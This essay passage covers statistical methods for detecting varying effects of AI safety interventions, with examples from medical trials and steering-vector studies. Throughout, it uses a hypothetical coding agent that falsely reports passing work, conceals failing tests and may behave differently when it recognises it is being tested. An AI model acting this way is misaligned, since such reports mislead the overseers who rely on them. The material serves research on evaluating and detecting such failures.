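If the effect doesn't vary, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 199 degrees of freedom, so it averages 199 and exceeds 233 only 5% of the time. In the example, Q is about 700. Medical researchers use the same statistic, Cochran's Q, to check whether the results of several trials of one drug differ by more than chance.

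For a precise average, new inputs are worth more than extra rollouts on old ones. The reverse holds for detecting variation. With a budget of 10,000 rollouts per arm, the test performs as follows:

| Inputs | Rollouts per arm on each | Spread from sampling alone | True spread detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 17.9 points | 6.1 points |
| 200 | 50 | 8.0 points | 4.2 points |
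| 50 | 200 | 4.0 points | 3.2 points |

Fifty inputs may not represent the population, though, and they leave little data for finding out what predicts the effect.

A true spread of 12.7 points around an average of zero could mean that half the inputs improve by 12.7 points and half get worse by the same amount. It could also mean that a tenth of them get worse by 38 points while the rest improve by about 4. An experimenter would treat these cases very differently, so plotting the estimates is useful in addition to calculating their spread.

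The most extreme estimates are usually too far from the average. Even if the intervention did nothing on any input, the worst of the 200 would appear about 22 points worse on average. With a true spread of 12.7 points, real differences between inputs account for 72% of the observed variance (161/225), so the best guess of an input's true effect lies 72% of the way from the average to its estimate. An input that seems 30 points worse is probably about 21 points worse. Fresh rollouts on the inputs with the most extreme estimates would check this directly.

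A significant Q can also reflect the choice of scale, because an intervention that halves the failure rate on every input has a larger absolute effect on inputs that fail more often. The chi-squared approximation is poor when failures are rare. At a 2% failure rate, for example, 50 rollouts produce one failure on average. The experimenter should then simulate trials in which the effect is constant and compare the observed spread with the spread in the simulations.

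### Subgroups chosen in advance

The variance test can establish that the effect varies, but not which features of an input predict it. The simplest way to find out is to name two groups before the trial, such as tasks with long and short test suites, and test whether the effect differs between them. Statisticians call this difference an interaction:

θ = τ_A − τ_B

Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor*, derive its variance for a trial with N cases in two equal arms, where a share s of the cases belongs to group A and the outcome has variance σ²:

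Var(θ̂) = 4σ² / [s(1 − s)·N]

The variance of the overall effect is 4σ²/N. With two groups of equal size, s(1 − s) is a quarter, so the interaction has four times that variance, and detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes four times the sample. If group A contains only a tenth of the cases, it takes 11 times the sample. An experimenter who picks tasks from a list can keep the multiple at four by drawing half of them from each group, but doctors who set such quotas may have to turn patients away.

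Smaller interactions require much larger samples, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting an interaction half as large as the overall effect takes 16 times the sample needed to detect the overall effect, and detecting one a fifth as large takes 100 times. Simulations run for Britain's health service and reported in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) agree with these figures. For the coding agent whose false reports fall from 2% to 1%, a trial of 2,300 tasks per arm can detect the overall effect. If the effect were 1.5 points in one half of the tasks and 0.5 in the other, detecting that difference would take about 9,000 tasks per arm.

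Researchers often skip the interaction test, test each group separately, and conclude that the treatment works in only one group because only that group's result is significant. Suppose a trial has 80% power overall and the effect is identical in two groups of equal size. Each group alone has about 51% power, so exactly one of the two results will be significant about half the time. In simulations with no true difference between groups, Brookes and colleagues found that separate tests wrongly suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of cases, depending mainly on whether the treatment had an overall effect, compared with the expected 5% for the interaction test.

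*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for reporting medical trials, recommends that researchers report the size of the interaction with a confidence interval, which subgroups they examined, and how many they had planned. In one survey it cites, 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, and only 42% of those used an interaction test.

Each additional subgroup tested is another chance of a false finding. If an experimenter records 20 unrelated yes-or-no features of each task, the chance that at least one shows a significant interaction by luck is 64%. Pairing these features defines 760 groups, such as long Python tasks, and comparing each group with the remaining tasks would produce about 38 false findings on average. Brookes and colleagues note that subgroup analyses are more common in trials that found no overall difference, which is when a false finding is most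 tempting. The best protection is to list a few groups before the trial, with a reason for each. Any other difference that turns up needs to be tested in a new trial.

### Grouping inputs by risk

Risk modelling replaces many input features with one, the predicted risk of failure without the intervention. The experimenter trains a statistical model to predict this risk from features such as length and subject, then divides the inputs into, say, four groups by predicted risk and compares the intervention's effect across them. This requires only one interaction test, and predicted risk often matters because an input that never fails cannot improve. However, risk modelling misses variation unrelated to risk. For example, if a long task and a task with failing tests are equally likely to end in a false report, they will fall into the same risk group even if an instruction helps only with the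 long one.

Sorting inputs by their measured failure rate in the control arm, instead of a predicted rate, creates a false pattern if the same rollouts are also used to estimate the effect. Suppose every input fails 20% of the time in both arms, so the intervention does nothing. With 50 control rollouts per input, the half of the inputs that happened to fail more often will average 24.5%, and the other half 15.5%. Both halves will average 20% in the treated arm, so the intervention will appear to reduce failures by 4.5 points in the first half and increase them by 4.5 points in the second. This is regression to the mean again, and using fresh control rollouts to estimate the effect removes it.

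### Causal trees and forests

A causal tree searches for groups automatically. Athey (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, a paper written with Guido Imbens, proposed building the groups with one part of the data and estimating their effects with another, which the paper calls honest estimation. Suppose the 200 inputs are coding tasks with an average effect of zero and an observed spread of 15 points. A simple version of the algorithm works like this:

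1. Divide the tasks at random into a building half and an estimating half, 100 in each. All rollouts on a task stay in the same half, as do close paraphrases of it.
2. In the building half, try every feature and every possible cut-off. Each one divides the tasks into a left and a right group, with n_L and n_R tasks and average effects τ̂_L and τ̂_R.
3. Score each division by (n_L·n_R / n)·(τ̂_L − τ̂_R)², where n is the total number of tasks, and keep the division with the highest score.
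4. Repeat the search inside each group, and stop when the groups become too small or further divisions add little.
5. Discard the effects measured in the building half. Sort the estimating half into the finished groups and calculate each group's effect from those tasks alone.

Suppose 40 tasks in the building half have long test suites and an average effect of −15 points, while the other 60 have an average effect of +10. Splitting the tasks by test suite length then scores 24 × 25², or 15,000. A split into two groups of 50 whose averages differ by 3 points by chance would score only 225. The squared deviations in the building half add up to about 22,500 (100 × 15²), and sampling accounts for about 6,400 of that, so test suite length explains nearly all of the true variation. If the pattern holds in the estimating half, the tasks there will estimate each group's effect to within about 2 points.

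The last step matters because the search tends to select differences that arose by chance. If the effect doesn't vary and the search covers 20 irrelevant features, the best division will typically show a difference of more than 3 points in the building half. In the estimating half, the same division will show no difference on average. Athey's version of the scoring rule also accounts for the lower precision of estimates from smaller groups. In simulations, the method's confidence intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should.

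In a drug trial, step 2 has to compare treated patients with different, untreated patients in the same group. With a language model, an experimenter can run every task in both arms, so each task has its own estimated effect and fitting the tree becomes an ordinary prediction problem.

A causal forest builds many trees on random subsets of the data and averages their predictions. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) shows that a single shallow causal tree can stay inaccurate for some inputs however large the sample grows. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) attributes this inaccuracy to the tree's greedy search, which chooses the best split at each step without looking ahead. Forests largely fix the problem, but they do not produce a short list of groups that a person can read.

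Splitting the data also leaves less data in each half. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) left honest estimation out of its main simulations for this reason and cites earlier work in which forests without it did better in a setting like a randomised trial. Omitting the split is reasonable when the aim is to predict effects as accurately as possible. But the split is worth the loss of data when the claim is that an intervention fails on a particular kind of task, because otherwise the chance variation that suggested the claim could also appear to support it.

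### Steering vectors that reverse

The best evidence that an AI intervention's effect can change sign between inputs comes from steering vectors. To make one, researchers average a model's activations on examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average on examples that don't. They then multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the model's activations while it answers new questions. Early studies mostly reported the average change in behaviour.

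Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, estimated the effect of steering on each question separately. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's attitudes and personality. For each question, they measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that showed the behaviour being steered, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a line to the seven points and used its slope as the effect on that question.

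For every behaviour, the effects ranged widely and some had the wrong sign. In several of the 40 sets, steering moved the model's preference the wrong way on nearly half of the questions. Sampling noise can't explain these reversals, because the researchers calculated the preference directly from the model's scores for the two answers. But some reversals may have been too small to change the model's answer.

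Some of the variation came from the position and wording of the answers rather than from the behaviour. Steering worked better in some sets when the desired answer was option A and in others when it was option B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the order of the answers when making the vectors. Its effect also depended on whether the desired answer was "Yes" or "No". These two features explained much of the variance in some sets but left most of it unexplained in others. An interaction test would correctly detect a difference between A and B questions, but an experimenter who cared about the behaviour would do better to ask each question in both orders and average the results.

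In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, posted online in 2026), Braun investigated why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. Braun tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 of the same sets, using 250 questions to make each vector and 500 others to test it. Steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

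Two properties of the activations predicted how well steering worked. The steering vector is the average, across training questions, of the difference between the activations for the two answers. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. When they pointed in different directions, they partly cancelled, so in the least steerable sets a typical difference was more than four times as long as the steering vector, compared with about twice as long in the most steerable sets. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two answers formed clearly separate clusters along the vector.

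An experimenter can check both properties before steering anything, but these properties predict which behaviours will be hard to steer, not which questions will reverse. Braun also made vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. If a set of questions was easy to steer with vectors from one kind, it was usually easy to steer with the others. The effects on individual questions agreed much less, and for some pairs of prompt types they were negatively correlated. So a list of the questions that reverse under one version of an intervention may be of little use for the next version.

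The same problem appears when models write freely. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or giving a warning, on 50 prompts and at many strengths, producing 1.4 million texts. A language model judged whether each text showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 600. As the strength increased, the success rate first rose and then fell, because steering too strongly made the text incoherent. The best strength varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. A trial at a single strength can therefore find that effects vary simply because that strength is too low for some inputs and too high for others.

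Fan and colleagues used the model's internal states during the first few words of an answer to partly predict whether the result would be too weak, successful or too strong. Their predictor achieved a macro-F1 of about 0.7 on concepts absent from its training data (the score averages accuracy over the three results, and 1 is perfect). In a drug trial, researchers could not use such a predictor to define subgroups, because it relies on measurements taken after treatment starts. With a language model, an experimenter can generate the first few words for every input as a pilot, use the predictions to form groups, and then run fresh rollouts in both arms.

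Other researchers are looking for earlier predictors, or for vectors that adapt to the input. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) studied directions extracted automatically from a model's activations and found that their geometry predicted how easily each could steer the model, but how often they were active together did not predict this reliably. *IDEEA* (2026) treats using one fixed vector for all inputs as a central limitation and chooses the steering direction according to the input.

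These results show that an intervention can help on average and still do harm on a large share of inputs, so a trial of any new intervention should check for inputs where the effect reverses. They don't show how often other interventions reverse, because adding the same vector to every input is a crude change and most of the evidence comes from small models answering questions about themselves.

### Detector errors that look like varying effects

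Tan and colleagues could read the outcome directly from the model's scores. For a concealed failure, an experimenter needs a detector, and most detectors work better on some inputs than on others. If the error rates on an input are the same in both arms, the apparent effect is

apparent effect = J(x)·τ(x)

where J(x) is the detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate on that input. Any variation in J will look like variation in the effect. Suppose an intervention halves the failure rate on all tasks, but the detector misses more failures in long transcripts:

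| | Short transcripts | Long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate, control to treated | 20% to 10% | 20% to 10% |
| Detector's sensitivity | 90% | 40% |
| Detector's false-positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| Flag rate, control to treated | 18% to 9% | 8% to 4% |
| Apparent effect | −9 points | −4 points |
| Apparent relative cut | 50% | 50% |

With enough tasks, an interaction test on the absolute effect would make the intervention appear to work better on short transcripts. A causal tree would find the same division, and honest estimation would confirm it, because splitting the data protects against chance findings but not against a detector that makes the same mistake in both halves. Differences in sensitivity can also hide a real difference in effect. If the true effect were −5 points where sensitivity is 80% and −10 points where it is 40%, the measured effect would be −4 points in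 both groups.

The relative cut is right in both columns only because specificity is perfect. If the detector flagged 10% of the honest reports in long transcripts, the flag rate there would fall only from 16% to 13%, an apparent cut of 19%.

The experimenter can correct for this by calibrating the detector separately in each group and dividing each apparent effect by that group's J. Fifty known failures per group would be enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 40%, but not from one of 80%. Calibration is harder with a causal tree because nobody knows the groups until the search is over. Either experts have to label cases from the final groups, or the experimenter has to restrict the search to features on which the detector has already been checked.

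If J is positive and the same in both arms, it can't make an improvement look like harm. So if the flag rate rises on some kind of task by more than chance would explain, either the intervention does harm there or it has changed the detector's error rates on those tasks. For example, an instruction to list every command might lead an agent to disclose skipped checks that it used to conceal, which would raise the flag rate without changing the failure rate. To tell which has happened, experts have to label outputs from both arms for that kind of task.

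## Groups that cannot be observed: latent classes and principal strata

Subgroup tests and causal forests divide inputs by recorded features, but the groups that matter may not match any single feature. Suppose again that the coding agent makes false reports for two reasons. On 60% of tasks it tends to lose track of what it has run, and on the other 40% it tends to conceal a failing test. Its false-report rate is 20% on both kinds of task. An instruction to list every command lowers the rate to 10% on the first kind but raises it to 25% on the second, where the agent has more to conceal. The overall rate falls from 20% to 16%.

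No log records which kind a task is, but several features are evidence of it. Latent class analysis combines these features to estimate the probability that a task is of a given kind. Principal strata are harder to recover, because membership depends on what would happen in a case both with and without the intervention, and a single run shows only one of the two.

### Inferring classes from features

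The experimenter first chooses features that exist before treatment, so that the intervention can't change them. Take three yes-or-no features that occur at these rates in the two classes:

| Feature of the task | Agent loses track | Agent conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Long test suite | 80% | 30% |
| Many files to edit | 70% | 20% |
| A test already fails | 20% | 70% |

A real experimenter doesn't know these rates or the class sizes and has to estimate them from how often the features occur together. If the features are independent within each class, the share of tasks with a given pattern of features r is

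P(r) = Σ_g π_g · Π_j θ_gj^(r_j) · (1 − θ_gj)^(1 − r_j)

where π_g is the size of class g, θ_gj is the share of that class with feature j, and r_j is 1 if the task has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The fitting algorithm starts from a guess at the sizes and rates, calculates how likely each task is to belong to each class, re-estimates the sizes and rates from those probabilities, and repeats until they settle.

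Three features and two classes give seven independent counts and seven unknowns, the same as for three detectors without trusted labels. The three-detector method is a latent class analysis whose classes are failures and non-failures. As with detectors, if two features nearly duplicate each other, such as the number of files and the number of lines, the analysis may produce a class that reflects only the duplication.

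The classes are defined without using the outcomes. Some methods fit the classes and the treatment effects together, but *Valid and Efficient Two-Stage Latent Subgroup Analysis with Observational Data* (Luo, Guo and Gu, 2026) warns that this increases the risk of data snooping, because the results can then influence how the classes are defined. *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes* (Lan, Kallus and Chou, 2026) went further and used different people to define the classes and to estimate the effects. In a trial of new recommendation models on about 24 million Netflix users, it defined the classes from 180 days of earlier behaviour by 10% of the users and estimated the effects on the other 90%.

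Nobody knows the right number of classes in advance. Lan and colleagues fitted models with two to seven classes and checked how well each predicted held-out behaviour. Adding a fifth class improved prediction four times as much as adding a sixth, so they chose five. If the number is wrong, each estimated effect is a weighted mixture of the true effects. Refitting the classes on a fresh set of tasks is also worthwhile, because an algorithm set to find five classes will find five in almost any data.

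Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a task belongs to each class. For a task with a long test suite, many files and no failing test, the product is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.269 for the "loses track" class and 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.007 for the "conceals" class. The task therefore has a 97% probability of belonging to the "loses track" class. For a task with a long test suite, few files and a failing test, that probability is 30%.

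### Why the likeliest class is a poor label

The tempting next step is to put each task in its likeliest class and compare the arms within each class. In the example, this puts 85% of tasks in the right class. But 12% of the tasks labelled "loses track" are really concealment tasks, and 20% of those labelled "conceals" are really the other kind. Each measured effect is therefore a mixture:

| Method | Effect where the agent loses track | Effect where it conceals |
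|---|---|---|
| Truth | −10 points | +5 points |
| Likeliest class | −8.2 points | +2.0 points |
| Every task weighted by its probability | −7.1 points | +0.7 points |

Weighting by probability mixes the classes even more, because every ambiguous task counts towards both. With either method, most of the harm to the second class disappears from the estimates.

Lan and colleagues correct for this by treating the mixture as something to solve for. If nothing else about a task changes the effect within its class, the expected effect on a task with features H is

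δ(H) = q₁(H)·τ₁ + q₂(H)·τ₂

where q₁ and q₂ are the membership probabilities and τ₁ and τ₂ are the effects in the two classes. A regression of the measured effects on the probabilities recovers −10 and +5. The price is precision. In the example, estimating the gap between the classes takes two to three times as many tasks as it would if the classes were visible. If every task had nearly the same probabilities, the regression would have nothing to work with.

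In one of Lan and colleagues' simulations, with 50,000 cases, the three classes had true effects of −1, 0 and 1, and a signal identified the class correctly 80% of the time. Assigning each case to its most likely class gave a typical error of 0.25, weighting cases by their class probabilities gave 0.42, and the correction gave 0.02. The 95% intervals from the first two methods contained the true effect only about a third of the time.

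A bigger trial doesn't fix misclassification, because a task with ambiguous features stays ambiguous however many other tasks the trial includes. Luo and colleagues suggest measuring more features, which can make misclassification rare enough to ignore, and give the example of a questionnaire with about 70 items. An experimenter with only a few features needs the correction, and should also allow for errors in the class model. When Lan and colleagues fitted that model to only 600 simulated histories, the 95% intervals contained the true value 85.9% of the time, and a further adjustment raised this to 93.0%.

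### Acute respiratory distress syndrome

Medical researchers have used latent classes to group patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of both lungs with many possible causes. Like sepsis, ARDS has a long record of failed drug trials. *The discovery of biological subphenotypes in ARDS* (Wildi, Livingstone and colleagues, 2021) reviews attempts to group these patients. In 2014, a latent class analysis of blood markers and clinical measurements from one trial found that two classes fitted best. About a third of patients were in the hyperinflammatory class, which had more shock and a 90-day mortality of 44%, compared with 23% in the milder class. Analyses of four other trials found the same two classes, and a different clustering method found a similar pair among Dutch patients.

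The classes also seemed to respond differently to treatment:

| Trial and comparison | Deaths, milder class | Deaths, hyperinflammatory class |
|---|---|---|
| ALVEOLI: high or low ventilation pressure, 90 days | 24% or 16% | 40% or 51% |
| FACTT: conservative or liberal fluids, 90 days | 18% or 26% | 50% or 40% |
| HARP-2: simvastatin or placebo, 28 days | 17% or 16% | 32% or 45% |

ALVEOLI tested the pressure that the ventilator maintains in the lungs at the end of each breath. Higher pressure appeared to help hyperinflammatory patients and harm the others, but the interaction was only just significant (p = 0.049). The fluid result is stronger, because the effects in the two classes differ by 18 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 based on the class sizes. Averaged over all patients, the rates in the table are about 27% with conservative fluids and 30% with liberal ones,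 a difference that chance could easily explain.

Reviews disagree about which fluid strategy was better for the milder class. *Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* gives 26% mortality with conservative fluids and 18% with liberal ones, the reverse of the table above. The figures come from a reanalysis of the trial by Famous, Delucchi and colleagues (2017), *Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Subphenotypes Respond Differently to Randomized Fluid Management Strategy*. The table above is more likely to be right, because Carolyn Calfee, the reanalysis's last author, co-wrote a later review whose own table agrees with Wildi and colleagues on fluids (Wilson and Calfee, 2020, *ARDS Subphenotypes*).

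*Longitudinal phenotypes in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome* later sorted the same trial's patients into three classes, with results in the same direction. In the class with the highest mortality, 58.5% died within 60 days on conservative fluids and 35.6% on liberal ones, while in the mildest class the rates were 16.2% and 19.4%. The article reverses the directions of the earlier result when citing Famous and colleagues, and so presents its own result as a contradiction.

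The evidence for simvastatin is weaker than it looks. Among hyperinflammatory patients, 27 of 84 died on the drug and 46 of 102 on placebo. Wildi and colleagues report p = 0.008, but a simple comparison of those counts gives about 0.07. The drug's effects in the two classes differ by about 14 percentage points, with a standard error of 8, so the difference could be due to chance. Rosuvastatin, a related drug, made no difference to hyperinflammatory patients in the SAILS trial. Wildi and colleagues mention that this may be because rosuvastatin has different chemical properties or because SAILS enrolled only patients with infections. Either could be true, but a chance finding in the simvastatin trial would explain the conflict just as well.

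All of these results come from reanalyses of finished trials. The original randomisation keeps the comparison within each class fair, but researchers could look for a difference across several treatments and outcomes. A prospective trial would identify each patient's class at enrolment and randomise within it, much as IMMUNOSEP sorted sepsis patients by immune state. In 2021 there was no bedside test for the ARDS classes, although four measurements could reproduce them with an AUROC of 0.95. PHIND, a study in 30 intensive care units in the UK and Ireland, has since used a rapid blood test to sort patients at enrolment. It did not test treatments, so the benefit of choosing treatment by class is still unproven.

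Even a real difference between classes may be a poor guide to individual cases. *Inflammatory Subphenotypes for Fluid Management in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Pensier and Lorne, 2026) discusses heart scans of 691 patients. Of the hyperinflammatory patients, 47% had the fast, low-resistance circulation that might benefit from extra fluid, compared with 11% of the others. But the function of the right side of the heart, which often limits how much fluid a patient can tolerate, did not differ between the classes. Liberal fluids may therefore harm some hyperinflammatory patients. This directly challenges the assumption behind Lan and colleagues' correction, that nothing else within a class changes the effect. Pensier and Lorne expect classes based on inflammation to be more useful for choosing drugs that act on inflammation.

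The ARDS classes have replicated well, but the differences in treatment effect between them have replicated much less. Similarly, finding the same classes of task in three datasets shows that the classes are stable, but it is not evidence that an intervention affects them differently.

### A proposal for AI inputs

The studies above sorted patients, students and viewers, but the same approach could be tried on inputs to a language model. For the coding agent, the experimenter would describe each task by features such as its length, the state of its tests and the wording of the request. Pilot rollouts without the intervention can add features such as how often the agent repeats a command or mentions a deadline. The experimenter would use these rollouts only to describe the task, and would run new ones for both arms of the trial.

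The experimenter fits the classes on one set of tasks, then holds them fixed and runs the trial on another set. The correction is then an ordinary regression of each task's estimated effect on its membership probabilities. With the classes from the example, 200 tasks and 50 rollouts per arm on each task, the standard error of the 15-point gap would be about 2 points.

Latent class analysis relies much less on the outcome data than a causal forest does. Two classes require only one comparison, and the experimenter can reuse them for the next intervention. But the analysis finds the strongest pattern in the features, which may be unrelated to the failure. For example, it might split coding tasks into Python and JavaScript. As with any other grouping, the experimenter also needs to calibrate the detector separately in each class.

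### Helped, harmed, and the same either way

For a yes-or-no failure, every case belongs to one of four principal strata. Magnusson, Schmidli and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian inference for a principal stratum estimand to assess the treatment effect*, call them benefiters, harmed, doomed and immune:

| | Fails with the intervention | Does not fail with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without it** | Doomed (D) | Benefiter (B) |
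| **Does not fail without it** | Harmed (H) | Immune (I) |

The control arm's failure rate is p₀ = B + D and the treated arm's is p₁ = D + H. Subtracting one from the other gives

B − H = p₀ − p₁

so the trial determines the difference between the shares helped and harmed, but neither share on its own. Suppose 10% of cases fail without the intervention and 4% with it. Then B is 6 points larger than H. Since D = 4% − H can't be negative, H is at most 4%. The possibilities run from the first row of this table to the last:

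| Harmed | Helped | Fail either way | Never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| 2% | 8% | 2% | 88% |
| 4% | 10% | 0% | 86% |

Every row produces the same two failure rates, so a larger trial can't distinguish between the rows. In general, the share helped lies between p₀ − p₁ (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. The share harmed is the share helped minus p₀ − p₁.

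Researchers often assume that the treatment harms nobody, which statisticians call monotonicity. This assumption selects the first row. If the treated arm fails more often than the control arm, the treatment must have harmed some cases and the assumption is false, but a lower failure rate doesn't confirm it. The assumption is risky for AI interventions because steering vectors often push a model the wrong way.

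Experimenters with a language model can narrow these bounds by running each input in both arms. If the model always gives the same output to the same input, this reveals every input's stratum. If outputs vary, the experimenter can estimate both failure rates for each input, apply the bounds to each input and average them. Suppose half of the inputs go from a 20% failure rate to zero and the other half from zero to 8%. The overall rates are still 10% and 4%, which on their own are compatible with no harm, but the per-input rates imply that the share helped is exactly 10% and the share harmed exactly 4%.

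Detector errors can look like harm in such a comparison. Suppose the model's outputs are fixed and the intervention harms nobody, as in the first row. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, whose errors are independent between the arms, would flag only the treated output on about 1.3% of inputs. Most of these would be false alarms on inputs that never fail. Errors also shift the bounds. A detector that misses half of all failures and raises no false alarms would give measured failure rates of 5% and 2%. The resulting bounds on the share helped, 3% to 5%, exclude the true value.

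### Comparing only the rollouts that do not mention a test

Principal strata also explain why it is a mistake to discard every rollout that mentions being tested and compare the arms on the rest. An experimenter might do this in response to evaluation awareness, out of concern that the model behaves well because it recognises the test.

Here is an intervention that has no effect on failures but makes the model mention tests more often:

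| Kind of task | Tasks | Mentions a test, control | Mentions a test, treated | Failure rate, both arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 700 | No | No | 2% |
| Slightly artificial | 200 | No | Yes | 20% |
| Obviously artificial | 100 | Yes | Yes | 10% |

Over all 1,000 tasks, each arm has 64 failures. Among rollouts that don't mention a test, the control arm has 54 failures in 900 tasks (6%) and the treated arm has 14 in 700 (2%). A useless intervention appears to cut the failure rate by two thirds, because it made the model mention tests on the 200 most failure-prone tasks and so removed them from the treated arm's sample. If it had made the model mention tests less often, it would have looked harmful.

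*Post-treatment problems* (Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre, 2026) gives a formula for this bias. Adapted to the example, the formula multiplies the share of the control arm's remaining tasks that the treated arm would have dropped (200/900) by how much more often those tasks fail than the others (18 points), which gives a bias of 4 points. The bias disappears only if the intervention leaves mentions unchanged or if the dropped tasks fail as often as the rest. Neither is likely when the same contrived details make the model both more likely to misbehave and more suspicious.

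Magnusson and colleagues faced this problem in a trial of siponimod, a drug for multiple sclerosis, in 1,651 patients. The drug slowed the progression of disability and also cut the relapse rate by more than half. Doctors wanted to know whether it slowed disability in patients who would not have relapsed even without it. Comparing the patients who did not relapse in each arm wouldn't answer this, because the treated group includes people who avoided a relapse only because of the drug. Magnusson and colleagues instead estimated the effect among patients who would not relapse under either treatment, using a statistical model with explicit assumptions about the strata. The median estimates of the reduction in the risk of disability progression were 15% to 20%, but the probability of any benefit was as low as 70% to 75% at some time points. Dropping the assumption that the drug never causes relapses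 changed the results little.

For the coding agent, the matching stratum consists of the tasks on which the model would not mention a test in either arm. If mentions depend mostly on the task, the experimenter can find these tasks by running pilot rollouts in both arms and keeping the tasks where mentions are rare in both. The experimenter then compares the arms using fresh rollouts on those tasks. In the example, this procedure would select the 700 natural tasks and correctly show no effect.

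If mentions of tests vary between rollouts of the same task, a pilot cannot isolate the stratum, and the experimenter can only bound the effect. Hazlett and colleagues show how to do this for cases that would have a given response if treated. In the example, 70% of tasks stay silent about tests when treated, and 2% of those fail. Without the intervention, the same tasks could account for anywhere from none to all of the control arm's 64 failures, which gives a failure rate between 0% and 9.1%. The effect therefore lies between an increase of 2 percentage points and a decrease of 7, so the data alone don't show whether the intervention helps or harms on these tasks.

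An assumption about the remaining tasks can narrow this. The overall effect is a weighted average of the effect on the silent tasks and the effect on the others, so

Δ_silent = [Δ_all − (1 − s)·Δ_others] / s

where s is the share that stays silent when treated. Here Δ_all is zero and s is 0.7. If the intervention changes the failure rate of the other tasks by at most 5 points in either direction, its effect on the silent tasks is at most about 2 points either way.

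Such assumptions need checking against the bounds. Hazlett and colleagues apply the method to a community policing programme in Liberia, which reduced reported mob violence by 0.23 incidents on average. If the programme had no effect in communities where no local watch group would have taken hold, it must have prevented 0.59 incidents on average in the others. But the bounds estimated without assumptions allow a reduction of at most 0.44 in those other communities, so the assumption of no effect fits the data only after allowing for sampling error.

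Experimenters most want to know the effect on cases where the model would not recognise the test in either arm. This stratum is even harder to identify, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Lee, Sales and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Latent Principal Stratification With Measurement Models*, developed a method for groups that researchers can measure only with error. In their studies of educational software, the hidden trait is how a student would use the program, and the program's logs provide several imperfect signs of it in the treated arm. Features recorded before the trial then predict the trait for students in the control arm.

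Applying this method to test recognition would require several signs of recognition, such as mentions, probe scores and the model's answers when asked whether a prompt is a test, as well as task features that predict recognition. The method assumes that these signs add no information about failure once recognition is known, which is doubtful for a probe that partly picks up prompt style. An experimenter has one advantage over the education researchers because the signs are available in both arms. Until someone validates these signs, the main result should remain the comparison over all rollouts, reported with the rate of mentions in each arm.

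## Proxy endpoints and how to validate them

A proxy endpoint, which medicine calls a surrogate endpoint, is a measurable outcome used in place of the one that matters. For example, an experimenter can't count how often a model recognises a test, so they count how often it mentions one. AI safety trials rely on many other proxies, using mild false reports in place of severe ones, planted failures in place of natural ones, and refusals of benchmark prompts in place of harm prevented in use. A proxy can correlate with the real outcome and still lead to the wrong conclusion about an intervention, so correlation, the usual defence of a proxy, is not enough to validate it.

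### The arrhythmia trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether these two drugs and a third did so.

Every patient first tried the drugs. By the end of March 1989 the trial had recruited 2,309 people, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). The trial randomised only those patients to an active drug or a placebo. This enrichment by a run-in period meant that the proxy had already improved in everyone who entered the comparison.

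The trial stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989 because too many patients on them were dying. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), the final count after an average of 10 months was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients on the drugs died from it, compared with 16 on placebo.

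A trial that counted extra beats would have reported a success. Extra beats did correlate with death, but possibly because damaged heart muscle causes both. In that case, suppressing the beats would have left the death rate unchanged. Since the death rate more than doubled, the drugs must also have done harm in some way that the count did not capture.

### The surrogate paradox

An intervention can improve a proxy that is positively associated with the outcome and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

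Suppose nobody can check the coding agent's claims on a large scale, so an experimenter counts vague reports ("everything should work now") because they are false more often than precise ones. An intervention trains the agent to write precisely. The agent complies, but it also starts to make precise claims about checks it never ran:

| | Control arm | Treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Vague reports | 2,000 | 500 |
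| False reports among them | 100 (5%) | 25 (5%) |
| Precise reports | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| False reports among them | 100 (1.25%) | 285 (3%) |
| All false reports | 200 (2%) | 310 (3.1%) |

Vague reports fall by 75%, and in both arms they are more likely to be false than precise ones. Yet the failure rate rises to 3.1%, when it would have dropped to about 1.4% if precise reports had been false only as often as in the control arm.

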